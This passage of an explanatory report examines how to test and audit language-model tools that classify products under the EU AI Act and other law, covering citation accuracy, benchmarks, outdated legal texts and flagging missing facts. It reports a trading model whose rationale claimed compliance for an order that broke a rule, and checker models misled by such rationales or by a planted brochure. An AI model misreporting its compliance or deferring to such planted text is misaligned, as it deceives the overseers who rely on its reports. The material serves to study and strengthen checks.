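Luo's team had four other models judge whether 256 of this model's orders were acceptable. The code had rejected half of these orders. The table gives the share of rejected orders that each of the four models wrongly accepted.

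| Checker (September 2026) | Sees the rules, account and order | Also sees the trader's rationale | Sees the rationale and must work through a list of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6.2% | 14.8% | 1.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.9% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5% | 18.3% | 15.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 20.3% | 17.6% | 17.0% |

For Claude Fable 5.1, the figures correspond to 8, 19 and 2 of 128 rejected orders. It didn't block any valid orders in these three conditions, so its low figure in the last column does not come from rejecting orders indiscriminately. For the other three checkers, the differences between columns could be chance. All four made fewer errors when Luo and colleagues also showed them the code's decision, which a checker in real use would not have.

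In every condition, the prompt told the checker not to treat the trader's rationale as authoritative. This general warning did not stop Claude Fable from wrongly accepting trades, but listing specific things to verify (such as cash, holdings, same-day purchases and price limits) did. All the wrong acceptances concerned limits on cash, holdings or borrowing, which the checker has to calculate, and none concerned the price limit or the ban on same-day resale.

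Trading rules are more exact than Annex III, and the experiment can't show whether the rationale misled the checker by its style or by its content. But the result suggests that, as a simple precaution, a checking model should classify the product from the facts and the law before it sees the proposal's reasoning, and then answer a fixed list of questions, such as whether the software evaluates people and whether it uses personal data.

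### Changing one fact at a time

The builder of a tool usually can't inspect a commercial model's internal states, but can change a product's description and see whether the proposed class changes. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) applies this approach to language models that reason about legal cases. It divides changes into those that should alter the result, because they affect an element of the law, and those that should not. A useful test set needs both, since a tool that always answers "high-risk" passes every test in which the change is irrelevant.

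The builder can choose the decisive fact in two ways. Changing a fact that is decisive under the statute tests whether the tool applies the law. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with their own statements, describes the alternative of changing whatever fact the reasoning called decisive, which tests whether that reasoning is faithful. The two tests can give different results, because a tool may apply the law correctly while displaying a reason that had no effect on its answer, or may follow its stated reason exactly even though that reason is legally wrong.

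The builder also has to repeat each run. The same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, so *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run is not firm evidence about faithfulness. Suppose a tool returns the wrong class in one run out of ten. Five runs will all return the right class 59% of the time, and 20 runs will do so 12% of the time. It takes 29 runs to bring the chance of missing the problem below 5%. Repeated runs also give the changed-fact tests a baseline. If the class already varies that often when the input stays the same, a single switch after an irrelevant change means little.

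### A CV-ranking system under test

A product described as "The software reads job applications and ranks the applicants for each vacancy by predicted suitability" is high-risk, like the software with the suitability score. A builder could start with these variants.

| Change to the description | Right result | What a wrong result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The software only files each application under the vacancy it names | Probably exempt under point (a) | The topic of recruitment alone decides the class |
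| Applicants get green, amber or red labels instead of ranks | Still high-risk | The tool looks for the word "rank" |
| The software ranks the recruitment agency's laptops by age, not its applicants | Not on the Annex III list | The tool ignores what the software evaluates |
| A recruiter approves every ranking | Still high-risk | The tool treats human approval as an exception |
| The vendor has a different name and uses another programming language | Still high-risk | Irrelevant details affect the class |
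| A retrieved brochure adds that the vendor's lawyers consider the product minimal-risk | Still high-risk | The tool defers to the provider's opinion |

The last variant applies the planted hint to a legal setting. If the proposed class drops, the builder should also check whether the reasoning mentions the lawyers.

Suppose the tool returns "high-risk" in all 20 runs of the original description, each time explaining that the ranking amounts to profiling, and still returns "high-risk" in 17 of 20 runs for the version that only files applications. The original classification was correct, but the ranking can't have been its only cause, because the tool usually gives the same answer without it. The explanation would be more credible if the filing version had come out as exempt in all 20 runs. Even then, deleting the ranking also deletes words such as "suitability", so the builder should repeat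 the test with the product described in other words.

A changed fact does not always change the class. If the software graded anonymous answer sheets that nobody could trace to an applicant, it would no longer profile anyone, because it would process no personal data. It would probably still be high-risk, since grading candidates is a value judgement that none of the four exceptions covers. The class should then stay the same, but the reasoning should no longer mention profiling. A test that compares only the classes would not catch a tool that still cited the profiling rule.

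Mayne and colleagues criticise earlier tests for editing cases until they no longer made sense, and for changing only one thing at a time when real decisions depend on combinations. A builder who removes the ranking from the description also has to remove the manual's page about sorting by score, or the tool receives contradictory evidence. The builder should also change some facts in pairs, for example by removing the ranking while adding a summary of each applicant's strengths. Mayne and colleagues' prediction method needs no special software. A colleague reads the tool's explanation for one product, predicts the class of the next variant and compares the prediction with the tool's answer.

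The builder should rerun the whole set whenever the model, the prompt or the legal text changes, and revise the expected results when the law changes, as it did in July 2026.

### What the audit record must hold

A later auditor can replay a classification, which means going through it again step by step, only if the record contains everything that went in and came out. For a tool that uses a language model, it should hold at least the following:

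- The input facts, with the full description, every document the user supplied and dated copies of any web pages. A link is not enough, because the vendor can rewrite the page.
- The version of the legal text, with its date and any guidelines or tariff edition that the tool used.
- The model and prompt versions, meaning the provider's exact name for the model, its settings, the complete prompts and the version of the surrounding software, including its rules.
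- The retrieved passages, in full and in the order in which the model received them, together with the candidates that the tool discarded.
- The output as the model returned it, with the class, the alternatives and the displayed reasoning, labelled as log, working text, summary or justification.
- The person's changes, with their reasons, the time, the person's name and what the screen showed when they decided.

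Luo and colleagues kept the trader's rationale, the order, the code's decision and the evidence given to each checker as separate records, rather than in a single file of "explanations". This let them show that the trader had claimed compliance in the rationale for an order that broke a rule.

Their project also shows why a tool should save raw output. An internal audit in October 2026 found that a decoding program had wrongly rejected 116 answers from Kimi K3 because of their format. The team had kept the original responses, so it could decode them correctly without asking the model again and perhaps getting different answers.

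Rerunning a fixed-rule tool gives the same class, but rerunning a model on a provider's servers may give a different one. Luo and colleagues warn that repeated requests may not reproduce the stored outputs, and that the model name a service reports doesn't prove which model answered. A provider may also retire the model before an authority asks about the case.

The auditor can still rerun the steps that ordinary code performed, check the stored output against the stored law, and, if the model is available, run it repeatedly to see how often it returns the stored class. A company that wants more control can run a downloadable model on its own machines and keep a copy of it.

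### Reasoning as a lawyer's brief

Some people accept that displayed reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its result, but still consider it useful. A lawyer writing a brief may have started from a hunch and found the authorities afterwards, but the judge can still check whether the facts are true, whether the provisions support the claims and whether the conclusion follows. On this view, a classification is right or wrong under the law however the model reached it, so a justification that survives checking is enough.

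Some researchers make related arguments about model reasoning in general. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, suggests in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that people should treat the chain of thought as a scratchpad the model uses for hard tasks rather than a full narrative of its thinking. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to how the hint experiments were scored, arguing that any verbal account of a huge parallel computation has to leave things out, so reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false.

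That is a fair criticism of the percentages, but an auditor may need to know about an omission, as when an accurate justification for "exempt" never mentions profiling. Fixing the list of steps in advance would make such omissions easier to spot. If the justification must address each of the four exceptions and the profiling rule, even when the answer is "no", a missing step is easy to see. The list of checks in *ReguSim* probably helped Claude Fable for a similar reason.

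The comparison with a brief also depends on a competent judge. Li and colleagues tested whether models can play that role, using analyses of security flaws in computer code. Three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-4.1) voted on each analysis after seeing the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the correct reference answer. Of 34 analyses that human reviewers had judged wrong, the models' vote marked only four as incorrect. The models overused "partially correct". On one set of analyses, their vote matched the human verdict 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have matched it 53% of the time.

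According to one analysis, a hidden character in the input would make a program reserve too little memory, so that copying the text would overflow it. The jury unanimously accepted this claim. The claim is wrong because the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same character. The argument referred to real functions and a familiar kind of flaw, and nothing in its form showed that it was wrong.

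When Li and colleagues required quoted evidence for every step, the jury of models went to the opposite extreme and accepted almost nothing. Two human experts agreed with each other much more than the jury agreed with either of them. These models are no longer the newest, and many steps in a classification are easier to verify than a claim about memory. The comparison with a brief is weakest for vague terms such as "narrow procedural task", where a skilled writer can make either answer look sound.

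If a competent person actually checks each step of a single classification, the company doesn't need to know what happened inside the model. That check is not enough if the company wants to rely on the tool for the next thousand products. A tool that reacts only to the word "recruitment" will classify a CV-ranking system correctly and give a persuasive justification. It will also assign that class to software that ranks a recruitment agency's laptops, which is wrong, and give an equally fluent justification. Even a careful review of the first justification would not expose this fault, but a changed-fact test would.

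## Do the cited provisions support the result?

A well-written explanation can be based on the wrong law, and readers can find this out only by reading the provisions it cites. Citations are easier to check than reasoning because the text of the law is public and doesn't depend on which model a tool uses. But a citation can fail in at least four ways, and a check that catches one may miss the others. The table illustrates each with the recruitment software that scores applicants.

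| Failure | Example | What can find it |
|---|---|---|
| The provision does not exist | The tool cites point 11 of Annex III, which lists only eight areas | A lookup in the official text |
| The provision exists but does not support the claim | The tool cites the point on essential services for a claim about hiring | Reading the provision next to the claim |
| The provision is right but too coarse | The tool cites "Article 6" and no paragraph | A program that rejects references without a paragraph |
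| A needed provision is missing | The tool cites the exception for narrow procedural tasks but not the profiling rule | A search for related rules, or a person who knows them |

A reference to a whole article can be too coarse to justify a classification. Article 6, for example, contains both the rules that make a system high-risk and the exceptions that exempt it, so citing "Article 6" alone supports either result.

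*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) adds further conditions, including the jurisdiction, the date and the status of the source. For example, a tool that presents the European Commission's draft guidelines as law cites the wrong kind of authority even if its conclusion is right.

### Invented law and misapplied law

The best-known measurement comes from American legal research. In spring 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 questions to three commercial products and GPT-4 and scored the answers by hand (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2024; published in a law journal in 2025). They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. About 17% of answers from LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and about 33% from Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research were hallucinated. GPT-4, which had no legal database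 to search, hallucinated more often.

Many of the errors involved real cases. Lexis+ AI described *Arturo D.*, a California ruling on vehicle searches, as good law and supported this with a working link to *People v. Lopez*, which had overturned *Arturo D.* Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer has to open the source and understand it to notice them.

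Both products have changed since then, so LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution with the figures. But it also reports that in April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, another Westlaw product. The closest later measurement, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, covers neither company. Its evaluators scored answers given in July 2025 to 200 US legal questions, without knowing who or what had written them. Three specialist products and ChatGPT all scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, but the specialist products scored six points higher than ChatGPT on the quality of their sources. A legal database therefore seems to improve the citations more than the answers.

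The strongest models now almost never invent statutory provisions. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, gave 33 models questions from Thai court decisions and checked whether the sections they cited existed. Working from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of its 6,157 cited sections and Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, which anyone can download, invented 53% of the sections it cited. A company that runs a small model on its own computers therefore still needs to check that cited provisions exist.

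Case citations are harder for models to recall than section numbers. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, 2026) tested 21 models without access to sources, and even the best scored below 7 out of 100 at supplying the right case. A customs tool that cites binding rulings by number should likewise take the rulings from a database rather than rely on the model's recall.

Models now cite the wrong real provision far more often than they invent one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) classifies 5,140 citations produced by 15 models. Of these, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% named a real provision that did not support the claim, and 1.6% named a provision that does not exist. Checking only that each provision exists would therefore have passed almost all the wrong citations. Accuracy ranged from 23.1% for the weakest model to 90.3% for GPT-5.4.

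A wrong citation can also look like a right one. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026) examines civil-law questions that Google's Gemma answered correctly without citing the right authority. Those answers contained 548 citations of other provisions, all in the proper format, and 42.2% were within 50 articles of the right one. A reviewer who knows roughly where the rule should be would have little reason to suspect those nearby citations.

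Search tools don't remove this problem. In the Thai test, the 13 proprietary models could search the law in force, and they found 69% to 88% of the sections the court relied on. But the court relied on only 36% to 61% of the sections they cited. Many of the extra sections were related law and barely affected the grade, but a person who confirms a classification still has to read them.

### 110 questions about the AI Act

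The test closest to AI Act classification is a challenge that the German company regenold ran between May and August 2026. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold describe its 110 open questions, which range from the definition of "risk" to cases with several companies. One annotator wrote the questions and a second reviewed them. Each question has a reference answer, up to five criteria that a correct answer must meet, and usually a list of provisions the answer should cite. GPT-5.4 judged the answers against the criteria, and ordinary code compared the cited provisions with the list.

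The organisers invited about 50 companies, laboratories and individuals, and five entered a specialist tool without seeing the questions. Two of the five chose to stay anonymous after receiving their results. For comparison, the organisers ran three general systems: GPT-5.5 with web search, GPT-5.5 with a simple program that retrieves five passages of the Act, and an unnamed model with built-in search. The table lists the systems by overall score.

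| System (2026) | Type | All criteria met | Right article | Right paragraph | Few extra references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharos Labs | specialist | 89.1% | 95.4% | 93.9% | 83.4% |
| Ansvar AI | specialist | 90.3% | 98.8% | 95.7% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.5 with retrieval | general | 89.4% | 98.5% | 90.5% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5 with web search | general | 89.1% | 99.1% | 89.7% | 52.3% |
| Antifragile AI | specialist | 81.2% | 92.4% | 70.8% | 50.9% |
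| Model with built-in search | general | 70.9% | 83.0% | 53.6% | 48.9% |
| Anonymous company | specialist | 80.6% | 81.0% | 67.7% | 41.1% |
| Anonymous university laboratory | specialist | 62.7% | 87.5% | 66.0% | 68.2% |

Only Pharos Labs and Ansvar AI beat all three general systems overall. The overall score is the geometric mean of eight measures, including brevity, tone and speed, and much of their lead comes from shorter answers and fewer superfluous references. They met every criterion on about the same share of questions as GPT-5.5 and its simple retrieval program. They were better at finding the right paragraph, but only by about three to five points.

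Every system found the right article more often than the right paragraph. The gap was under two points for Pharos Labs and 29 points for the model with built-in search. The anonymous company's tool answered about 81% of the questions fully correctly but found only 68% of the expected paragraphs. Across all answers, answering correctly and finding the expected paragraphs were only weakly related, so a buyer who tests only a tool's conclusions will learn little about its citations.

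Even the paragraph measure is fairly lenient. It checks citations only down to the paragraph, so "Article 6(3)" counts as a full match whichever of the four exceptions the tool applied. A classification depends on the specific point within the paragraph, which the benchmark doesn't test.

The organisers also ran a harder version, which put a long conversation before each question and then told the system its answer might contain hallucinations. The best systems' scores barely changed. The weakest general system improved by five points, probably because the objection gave it a second attempt at questions it had answered poorly.

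### Scoring the gas-supply question

For each question, the organisers compared the set of expected provisions, E, with the set the tool cited, F:

reference correctness = 100 × (number of provisions in both E and F) ÷ (number in E)

They then averaged the result over all questions with expected provisions. In one hard question, a private contractor runs a region's gas supply for the local government. It licenses an AI system, adjusts it with local data and puts it into service under its own brand. The question asks which parts of the Act the contractor should read to classify the system and itself, and whether it must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, a study of how a high-risk system could affect people's rights. The annotators expected six provisions, and Pharos Labs' tool cited three.

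| Expected provision | What it settles | Cited by Pharos Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6(2) | Uses on the Annex III list are high-risk | no |
| Annex III, point 2 | Critical infrastructure is on the list | yes |
| Article 25(1) | Another company can take on the provider's duties | yes |
| Article 16 | Duties of providers | no |
| Article 26 | Duties of deployers | no |
| Article 27(1) | Who must assess the effects on fundamental rights | yes |

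The tool cited three of the six expected provisions, so it scored 100 × 3 ÷ 6, or 50%. Matching by article alone gives the same score because the other three provisions were missing altogether. The measure for extra references divides the number of expected provisions by that number plus the number of unexpected ones. The tool cited no unexpected provisions, so it scored 6 ÷ (6 + 0), or 100%, on this measure despite omitting half of the expected provisions.

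The tool's answer mentioned "Article 16 obligations", but its reference list omitted Article 16. A list at the end of an answer can differ from the text above it, and a reviewer who checks only the list would not notice. Across both versions of the challenge, 15 of the 16 answers to this question missed at least one expected provision.

Virgolin and colleagues did not measure groundedness, because they would have needed to see the passages each tool retrieved and feared that requiring these would deter contestants. Their reference scores show only whether a tool named the expected provisions. An answer that met all the criteria could score full marks even if it added a false claim.

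### When "not necessarily" is the wrong answer

Systems most often failed the question of whether an AI system that structures or deduplicates information for an Annex III use is high-risk. Most answered "not necessarily", but the annotators wanted a plain "no", and the judging model gave a fail in 45 of 48 judgements. It gave a fail in 43 of 48 on a similar question about systems that detect patterns in past decisions.

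"Not necessarily" is the better legal answer to both questions, because neither rules out profiling, which overrides the exceptions. The organisers included this qualification themselves, in the conversation they placed before each question in the harder version of the test.

Virgolin and colleagues concede that these failures may partly reflect the annotator's preference. A person reviewed 50 of the judging model's decisions and agreed with all of them. But the model had instructions never to question the criteria, so the agreement shows that it applied the criteria consistently, not that the criteria state the law correctly.

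The effect on the scores is small. These were two of the 12 questions that Pharos Labs' tool failed, out of 110 in the easier version. The effect on future tools could be larger, because tuning a tool to this benchmark would teach it to leave out the profiling rule. Before relying on a score, a buyer should read the questions that nearly all systems fail, because the answer key may be wrong on them.

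### Following the cross-references

The gas-supply answer failed because provisions were missing, which is the hardest failure to see. Search programs usually look for passages similar in meaning to the question, but laws often put the decisive rule in another provision and refer to it.

A Korean research-funding rule, for example, limits the share of its overhead budget that a university may pay out as staff bonuses. The article on universities contains no percentage and only applies the rules for government research institutes to universities. The limit, 10% of the institution's overhead for the year, is in the article on institutes, so a search for "university" and "bonus" may find the first article and miss the second.

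Ju and Lee (2026), in *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering*, treat a question as answered only when the tool has found every rule that governs it. They call this set of rules a closure. Their system, RefWalk, works in five steps.

1. Before any question arrives, ordinary code records the cross-references in the regulations as links. The phrase "as prescribed by the Presidential Decree", for instance, becomes a link from the statute to the decree.
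2. A language model reduces the question to a topic and its conditions, such as who is acting, when and for what amount.
3. A search collects 50 candidate articles. Starting from up to ten of them, the system adds the articles one link away, with a lower score because they are indirect evidence.
4. A second model ranks the candidates against the original question, against the topic and conditions, and against both together. Each article keeps its best rank, so an article that matches only one version of the question is not lost in an average.
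5. The answering model must write each claim under the article it comes from, and only then the final answer.

Ju and Lee tested it on 231 questions about 12 Korean regulations, from statutes down to an operating manual. A language model wrote 175 of the questions, and the other 56 came from a public agency's question board. The table shows how often the first ten results contained every article the answer needed.

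| Type of question | Ordinary search by meaning | RefWalk |
|---|---|---|
| One article | 85.4% | 89.6% |
| Two or more articles, or a condition | 48.1% | 59.3% |
| Several documents or many articles | 13.3% | 20.0% |
| The same, with conditions | 5.3% | 10.5% |
| All questions | 38.5% | 45.9% |

RefWalk did better on every question type, but on the hardest type it still missed at least one needed article nine times out of ten. Those questions require six articles on average, in chains about three links long, and RefWalk follows only one link from where it starts. It tries to find every needed article but does not guarantee that it will. On 100 questions about US health-privacy rules, which have few cross-references, ordinary search found at least 90% of the needed rules. The AI Act is probably more like the Korean regulations, since its Article 6 depends on two annexes and a list of product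 laws.

Writing each claim under the article it cites made the citations more reliable. With a 35-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, 68.0% of RefWalk's citations were correct, compared with 57.0% when the same model wrote freely and listed its sources at the end. But RefWalk found slightly fewer of the needed articles, 53.6% compared with 56.3%. Ju and Lee accept this because they consider a false citation far more dangerous than a missing one.

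That ranking does not apply well to classification. A reviewer can open a false citation and reject it, but nothing on the screen shows that the tool left out the profiling rule. Article 6 has few relevant rules, so a tool can avoid the problem there by always retrieving the four exceptions and the profiling rule together.

Ju and Lee's paragraph-level results also agree with regenold's. RefWalk's citation F1 score fell from 54.9 to 38.1 when references had to match the exact paragraph or item.

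### Checking quotations with software

The tariff system from Shanghai returns word-for-word quotations from the legal notes. A quotation helps the reviewer only if it is accurate, which a program can check by comparing it with the official text. *GRACE* (2026), a study of Canadian law, sorts quotations into exact matches, altered or stitched-together passages that software can still trace to the statute, and untraceable passages. Both small models in the study produced many more untraceable quotations when they had to answer without the statute's text.

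A compliance tool should accept a quotation only if it matches the law's text exactly, apart from spacing, because joining separate fragments can reverse a rule's meaning by leaving out "not" or "unless". The tool should also look for the quotation in the provision it cited, not just anywhere in the law. In a simpler design, the model returns only the reference and the software inserts the whole paragraph from its stored copy, so the model cannot misquote it.

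The stored copy of the law must be complete. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) argues that reported rates of invented citations depend on how much law the reference database covers, because a real provision missing from the database looks invented. The problem is serious for case law but minor for the AI Act or a national tariff, which have official consolidated texts.

None of this shows that the quoted paragraph supports the claim. Some developers use another model to check this. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested five models on 1,300 excerpts from court briefs with inserted errors. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score of 55.0% implies that only about four in ten of its warnings were correct. It needed 15 steps per excerpt, and all the models struggled with the subtler errors. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) reports that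 checkers are worst at detecting wrong page or paragraph references and misstated content.

The judging model in the Colombian study did better. Its warnings of a wrong or invented citation agreed with a three-person legal team in 91% of cases, but it had a scoring rubric for each answer, which a tool in daily use lacks. A checking model can probably help a reviewer decide which citations to open first, but it isn't reliable enough to replace reading them.

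### Citations that go stale

A citation can pass every check so far and still be wrong because the law has changed. Suppose that in June 2026 a tool classified a wireless gas alarm with an AI safety component as high-risk under Article 6(1), citing the right paragraph and quoting it exactly. The alarm needed an outside assessment only because of harmless radio interference. Since the amendment of 27 July, an assessment needed only for that reason no longer counts, so the alarm is not high-risk under that paragraph.

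Part of that change is in newly inserted paragraphs, so a program that compares only the quoted sentence with the current law might find no difference. The program has to check the whole article and the definitions the article uses.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested how using the wrong version of a law affects a model's answers. They gave 13 downloadable models the sections on which a Thai court had relied, either as they stood on the day of the decision or as they stand now, and graded the answers out of ten with the Thai bar examiners' scheme. For sections that lawmakers had since amended, the current text lowered the score by 0.25 points on average. The loss was 0.45 points where the amendment had changed the relevant rule and zero where it had changed only the wording. Citation scores hardly changed, because the section numbers were still right.

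One of their cases concerns a woman who died leaving no spouse, children or parents. Her sister claimed a social-security payment, and in 2014 the court refused because the law did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. A model that applies today's text to the case awards the sister the money and cites the correct section, but in the wrong version. In product classification, the usual risk is that a model applies an old text to a new product, and there too the cited section can be correct while the version is wrong.

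The regenold benchmark's answer key reflects the law as of 1 May 2026, but the last tests took place in mid-August. A tool that had already loaded the July amendment could have lost marks for applying the current law. One question asks about an industrial robot with an AI module that slows it near workers, and the key refers to the AI Act's conformity assessment. That answer is probably out of date, because the amendment moved machinery to another part of Annex I.

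The remedy is to store every version of each provision with the dates when it applies. In the Thai test, software filtered the search results by date before the model saw them, so the model never had to choose a version. Filtering after the model has written its answer is riskier. Magesh and colleagues suspected that Westlaw's tool removed citations of overruled cases at that stage, which left the outdated statement without a source. For the AI Act, the software needs both today's date and the date on which the duties will apply, because a provider may be classifying a product for a launch in 2028.

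Citing specific paragraphs makes classifications easier to correct later. When the law is amended, software can find every stored classification that cites a changed paragraph or a definition that paragraph uses, and send it back to a reviewer. If the records cite only "Article 6", a company has to reopen all its classifications under the Act, including those for recruitment tools that an amendment about product safety does not affect.

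## Does the tool say what it does not know?

A tool can cite the right paragraphs in the right version and still lack a fact needed to apply them. For example, the profiling rule can't determine the class if the product description doesn't specify whether the software evaluates people. A tool that proposes a class anyway relies on an assumption, usually without showing it on the screen.

### Four kinds of gap

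| Gap | Example | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | The description of a steel plate omits its thickness, which decides the subheading | The supplier |
| Missing document | Nobody has supplied the laboratory report on a fabric's fibre content | The seller or the laboratory |
| Unsettled legal term | Lawyers disagree on whether Article 6(3) contains a separate test of risk | An authority for the time being, and finally the Court of Justice |
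| Boundary case | Two tariff headings are defensible for a washing machine's control board | The person who answers for the choice, or customs through a binding ruling |

Each kind needs a different response. The user can supply a missing fact, but not the meaning of an unsettled term, because the user doesn't know what the Court of Justice will decide. A form that requires an answer anyway will collect guesses. A tool can do better by showing the class under each reading of the term and naming the event that should reopen the question, such as the publication of the Commission's final guidelines.

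A missing document is often easy to overlook because someone has already stated the fact it would prove. If the seller says the fabric is 60% cotton, the tool can classify it on that basis, but the record should show that the figure comes only from the seller's statement.

A boundary case stays unresolved even when every fact is known and lawyers agree on what the words generally mean. A ruling on one may settle little beyond that product, whereas a ruling on an unsettled term helps every provider.

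### Cautions and flags

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* discusses a tenant who writes that the landlord will not repair the heating but doesn't mention where the flat is. It counts the reply "I cannot give legal advice about housing law" as suitably cautious but unhelpful. The tenant still doesn't know that the answer depends on where the flat is. The hedged sentences that Tao and colleagues counted in the reports of compliance checkers have the same defect, since a reader of "may be high-risk" can't tell what the doubt is about.

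Extending the wording that Tao and colleagues recommend, a useful flag has four parts:

- the missing item, so that someone can look for it
- the provision that makes it matter, so that a lawyer can check that it does
- the result under each possible answer, so that the user sees what is at stake
- the person who can supply the answer

### Software that removes duplicate job applications

Suppose a vendor sells software that finds and removes duplicate job applications. Annex III, point 4(a), lists software that analyses and filters job applications, so it covers this product. The product may still be exempt as a narrow procedural task. Recital 53, part of the explanatory text before the Act's articles, gives the detection of duplicates "among a large number of applications" as an example of such a task (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition*). But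 the exemption does not apply if the software profiles applicants.

Comparing names and email addresses uses personal data but does not evaluate anyone. The software would probably be profiling if it also counted how often each person had applied and marked frequent applicants as less serious. A product sheet may not mention such a feature, so the tool could flag this as missing information.

| Part | Text |
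|---|---|
| Proposal | Exempt under Article 6(3)(a), if the software does not profile applicants |
| Missing item | Whether the software assesses anything about applicants, such as how often or how seriously they apply. The product sheet says only that it "cleans up the applicant pool". |
| Why it matters | Annex III, point 4(a), covers the filtering of job applications. Article 6(3)(a) exempts narrow procedural tasks, but the final subparagraph of Article 6(3) allows no exemption for a system that profiles people. |
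| If it does not | Exempt. The provider must document the assessment and register the system (Articles 6(4) and 49(2)). |
| If it does | High-risk. The full requirements apply from 2 December 2027. |
| Who can answer | The engineer responsible for the matching function, from the list of data it reads and stores |

The plain "no" that the answer key of Virgolin and colleagues rewarded for almost this question would have left out the condition.

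The tool might need to flag two more points. The recital describes detecting duplicates, not deleting them, and a false match between two people with the same name could keep one of them from getting a job. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the draft guidelines also interpret "analysing and filtering" broadly where the analysis may restrict access to job opportunities. It is therefore somewhat unsettled whether automatic deletion is still a narrow procedural task. The vendor can avoid the question by having the software only mark suspected duplicates, which is all the recital describes.

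The other flag concerns the rest of the product. According to the European Commission, a duplicate remover sold as part of a suite that ranks applicants keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and feeds no outputs that materially influence individual cases. The vendor's sales material and system diagrams should show whether it meets these conditions.

### Missing facts in unemployment claims

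Language models tend not to flag gaps unless something makes them. The clearest evidence comes from unemployment insurance, where officials must constantly decide whether they know enough to rule on a claim. For *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), Afane, Ouyang and colleagues wrote 250 questions based on training materials from Colorado's labour department. In 56% of the questions they withheld one to four facts that the decision required, so the right answer was "inconclusive".

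All the systems had the same statutes and official guidance. With an ordinary prompt, the four commercial systems recognised an average of 15% of the incomplete cases. The team then added instructions to defer when critical facts were missing. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| System (2026) | Complete cases, ordinary prompt | Incomplete cases, ordinary prompt | Complete cases, with instructions | Incomplete cases, with instructions |
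|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | not tested | not tested |

The instructions made GPT-5.2 defer when it should, but also in many cases it could have decided. With the ordinary prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 denied benefits in 94 of 139 incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact.

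The team's own system, called SPEC, was right on 89% of both kinds of case. It runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and divides the work into three steps after retrieving the relevant law:

1. One agent lists everything the law requires for a decision and decides nothing.
2. A second compares each requirement with the facts, quotes the passage that satisfies it or marks it as unaddressed, and judges whether the omission could affect the outcome.
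3. A third reviews these judgements and may overturn them. If a critical gap remains, the system returns "inconclusive" and names what is missing.

The separation seems to matter. When the second and third agents were merged, the system recognised only 70% of the incomplete cases.

The same team wrote the test and the system. They deleted facts cleanly, while real files contain vague or conflicting statements. The models are about a year old. The method should still work for Article 6(3), where the list of requirements is short enough for a lawyer to write once, and that list would replace the first agent.

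Stronger reasoning alone may not make a tool better at flagging what it does not know. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which models silently filled in omitted facts 41.1% of the time, and another in which training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at abstaining.

### When a review is worth its price

If the gap remains, the tool can abstain. A tool that abstains more often decides a smaller share of the cases, and should make fewer errors among those it decides. How often it should abstain depends on how serious the errors would be.

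Suppose a wrong class costs a company €50,000 and a review that would catch the error costs €500. If the tool's confidence in its proposal is c, the expected cost of accepting it unreviewed is (1 − c) × €50,000. A review is worth its price when

(1 − c) × 50,000 > 500

which holds whenever c is below 99%. More generally, the threshold is 1 minus the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. The company should therefore refer every case in which the tool's confidence is below 99%.

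The threshold can differ by class. If wrongly treating a system as high-risk costs only €5,000 in paperwork, a "high-risk" proposal needs review only below 90%, while an "exempt" proposal keeps the stricter threshold. The threshold also depends on how many errors reviewers catch. If they catch only 70%, a review saves less, and the 99% threshold falls to about 98.6%.

In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) measured the trade-off on American case law. Each question gave a passage citing a case, five candidate statements of what that case decided, and the option "none of these". In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the right statement with a similar one from another case, so "none of these" was correct. Six ordinary language models still picked a statement in 38% to 86% of those questions.

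Demir also tested decision models, a new type of model that returns a probability for each option instead of text. The most cautious, TypeSafe's Jev, wrongly picked a statement in 30% of the questions that did not contain the right one, but it also chose "none" in 26% of the questions that did.

Combining the two types reduced wrong citations. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash alone gave a wrong citation on 18.4% of questions. When Demir accepted its answer only if one of the decision models, from Perplexity, agreed, this fell to 9.4%, but needless reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Demir's penalty for a policy is the reviews plus k times the wrong citations, where k is how many times worse a wrong citation is than a needless review. For 100 questions, the penalties are as follows, in units of one review.

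| Policy | Wrong citations | Needless reviews | Cost at k = 1 | Cost at k = 5 | Cost at k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
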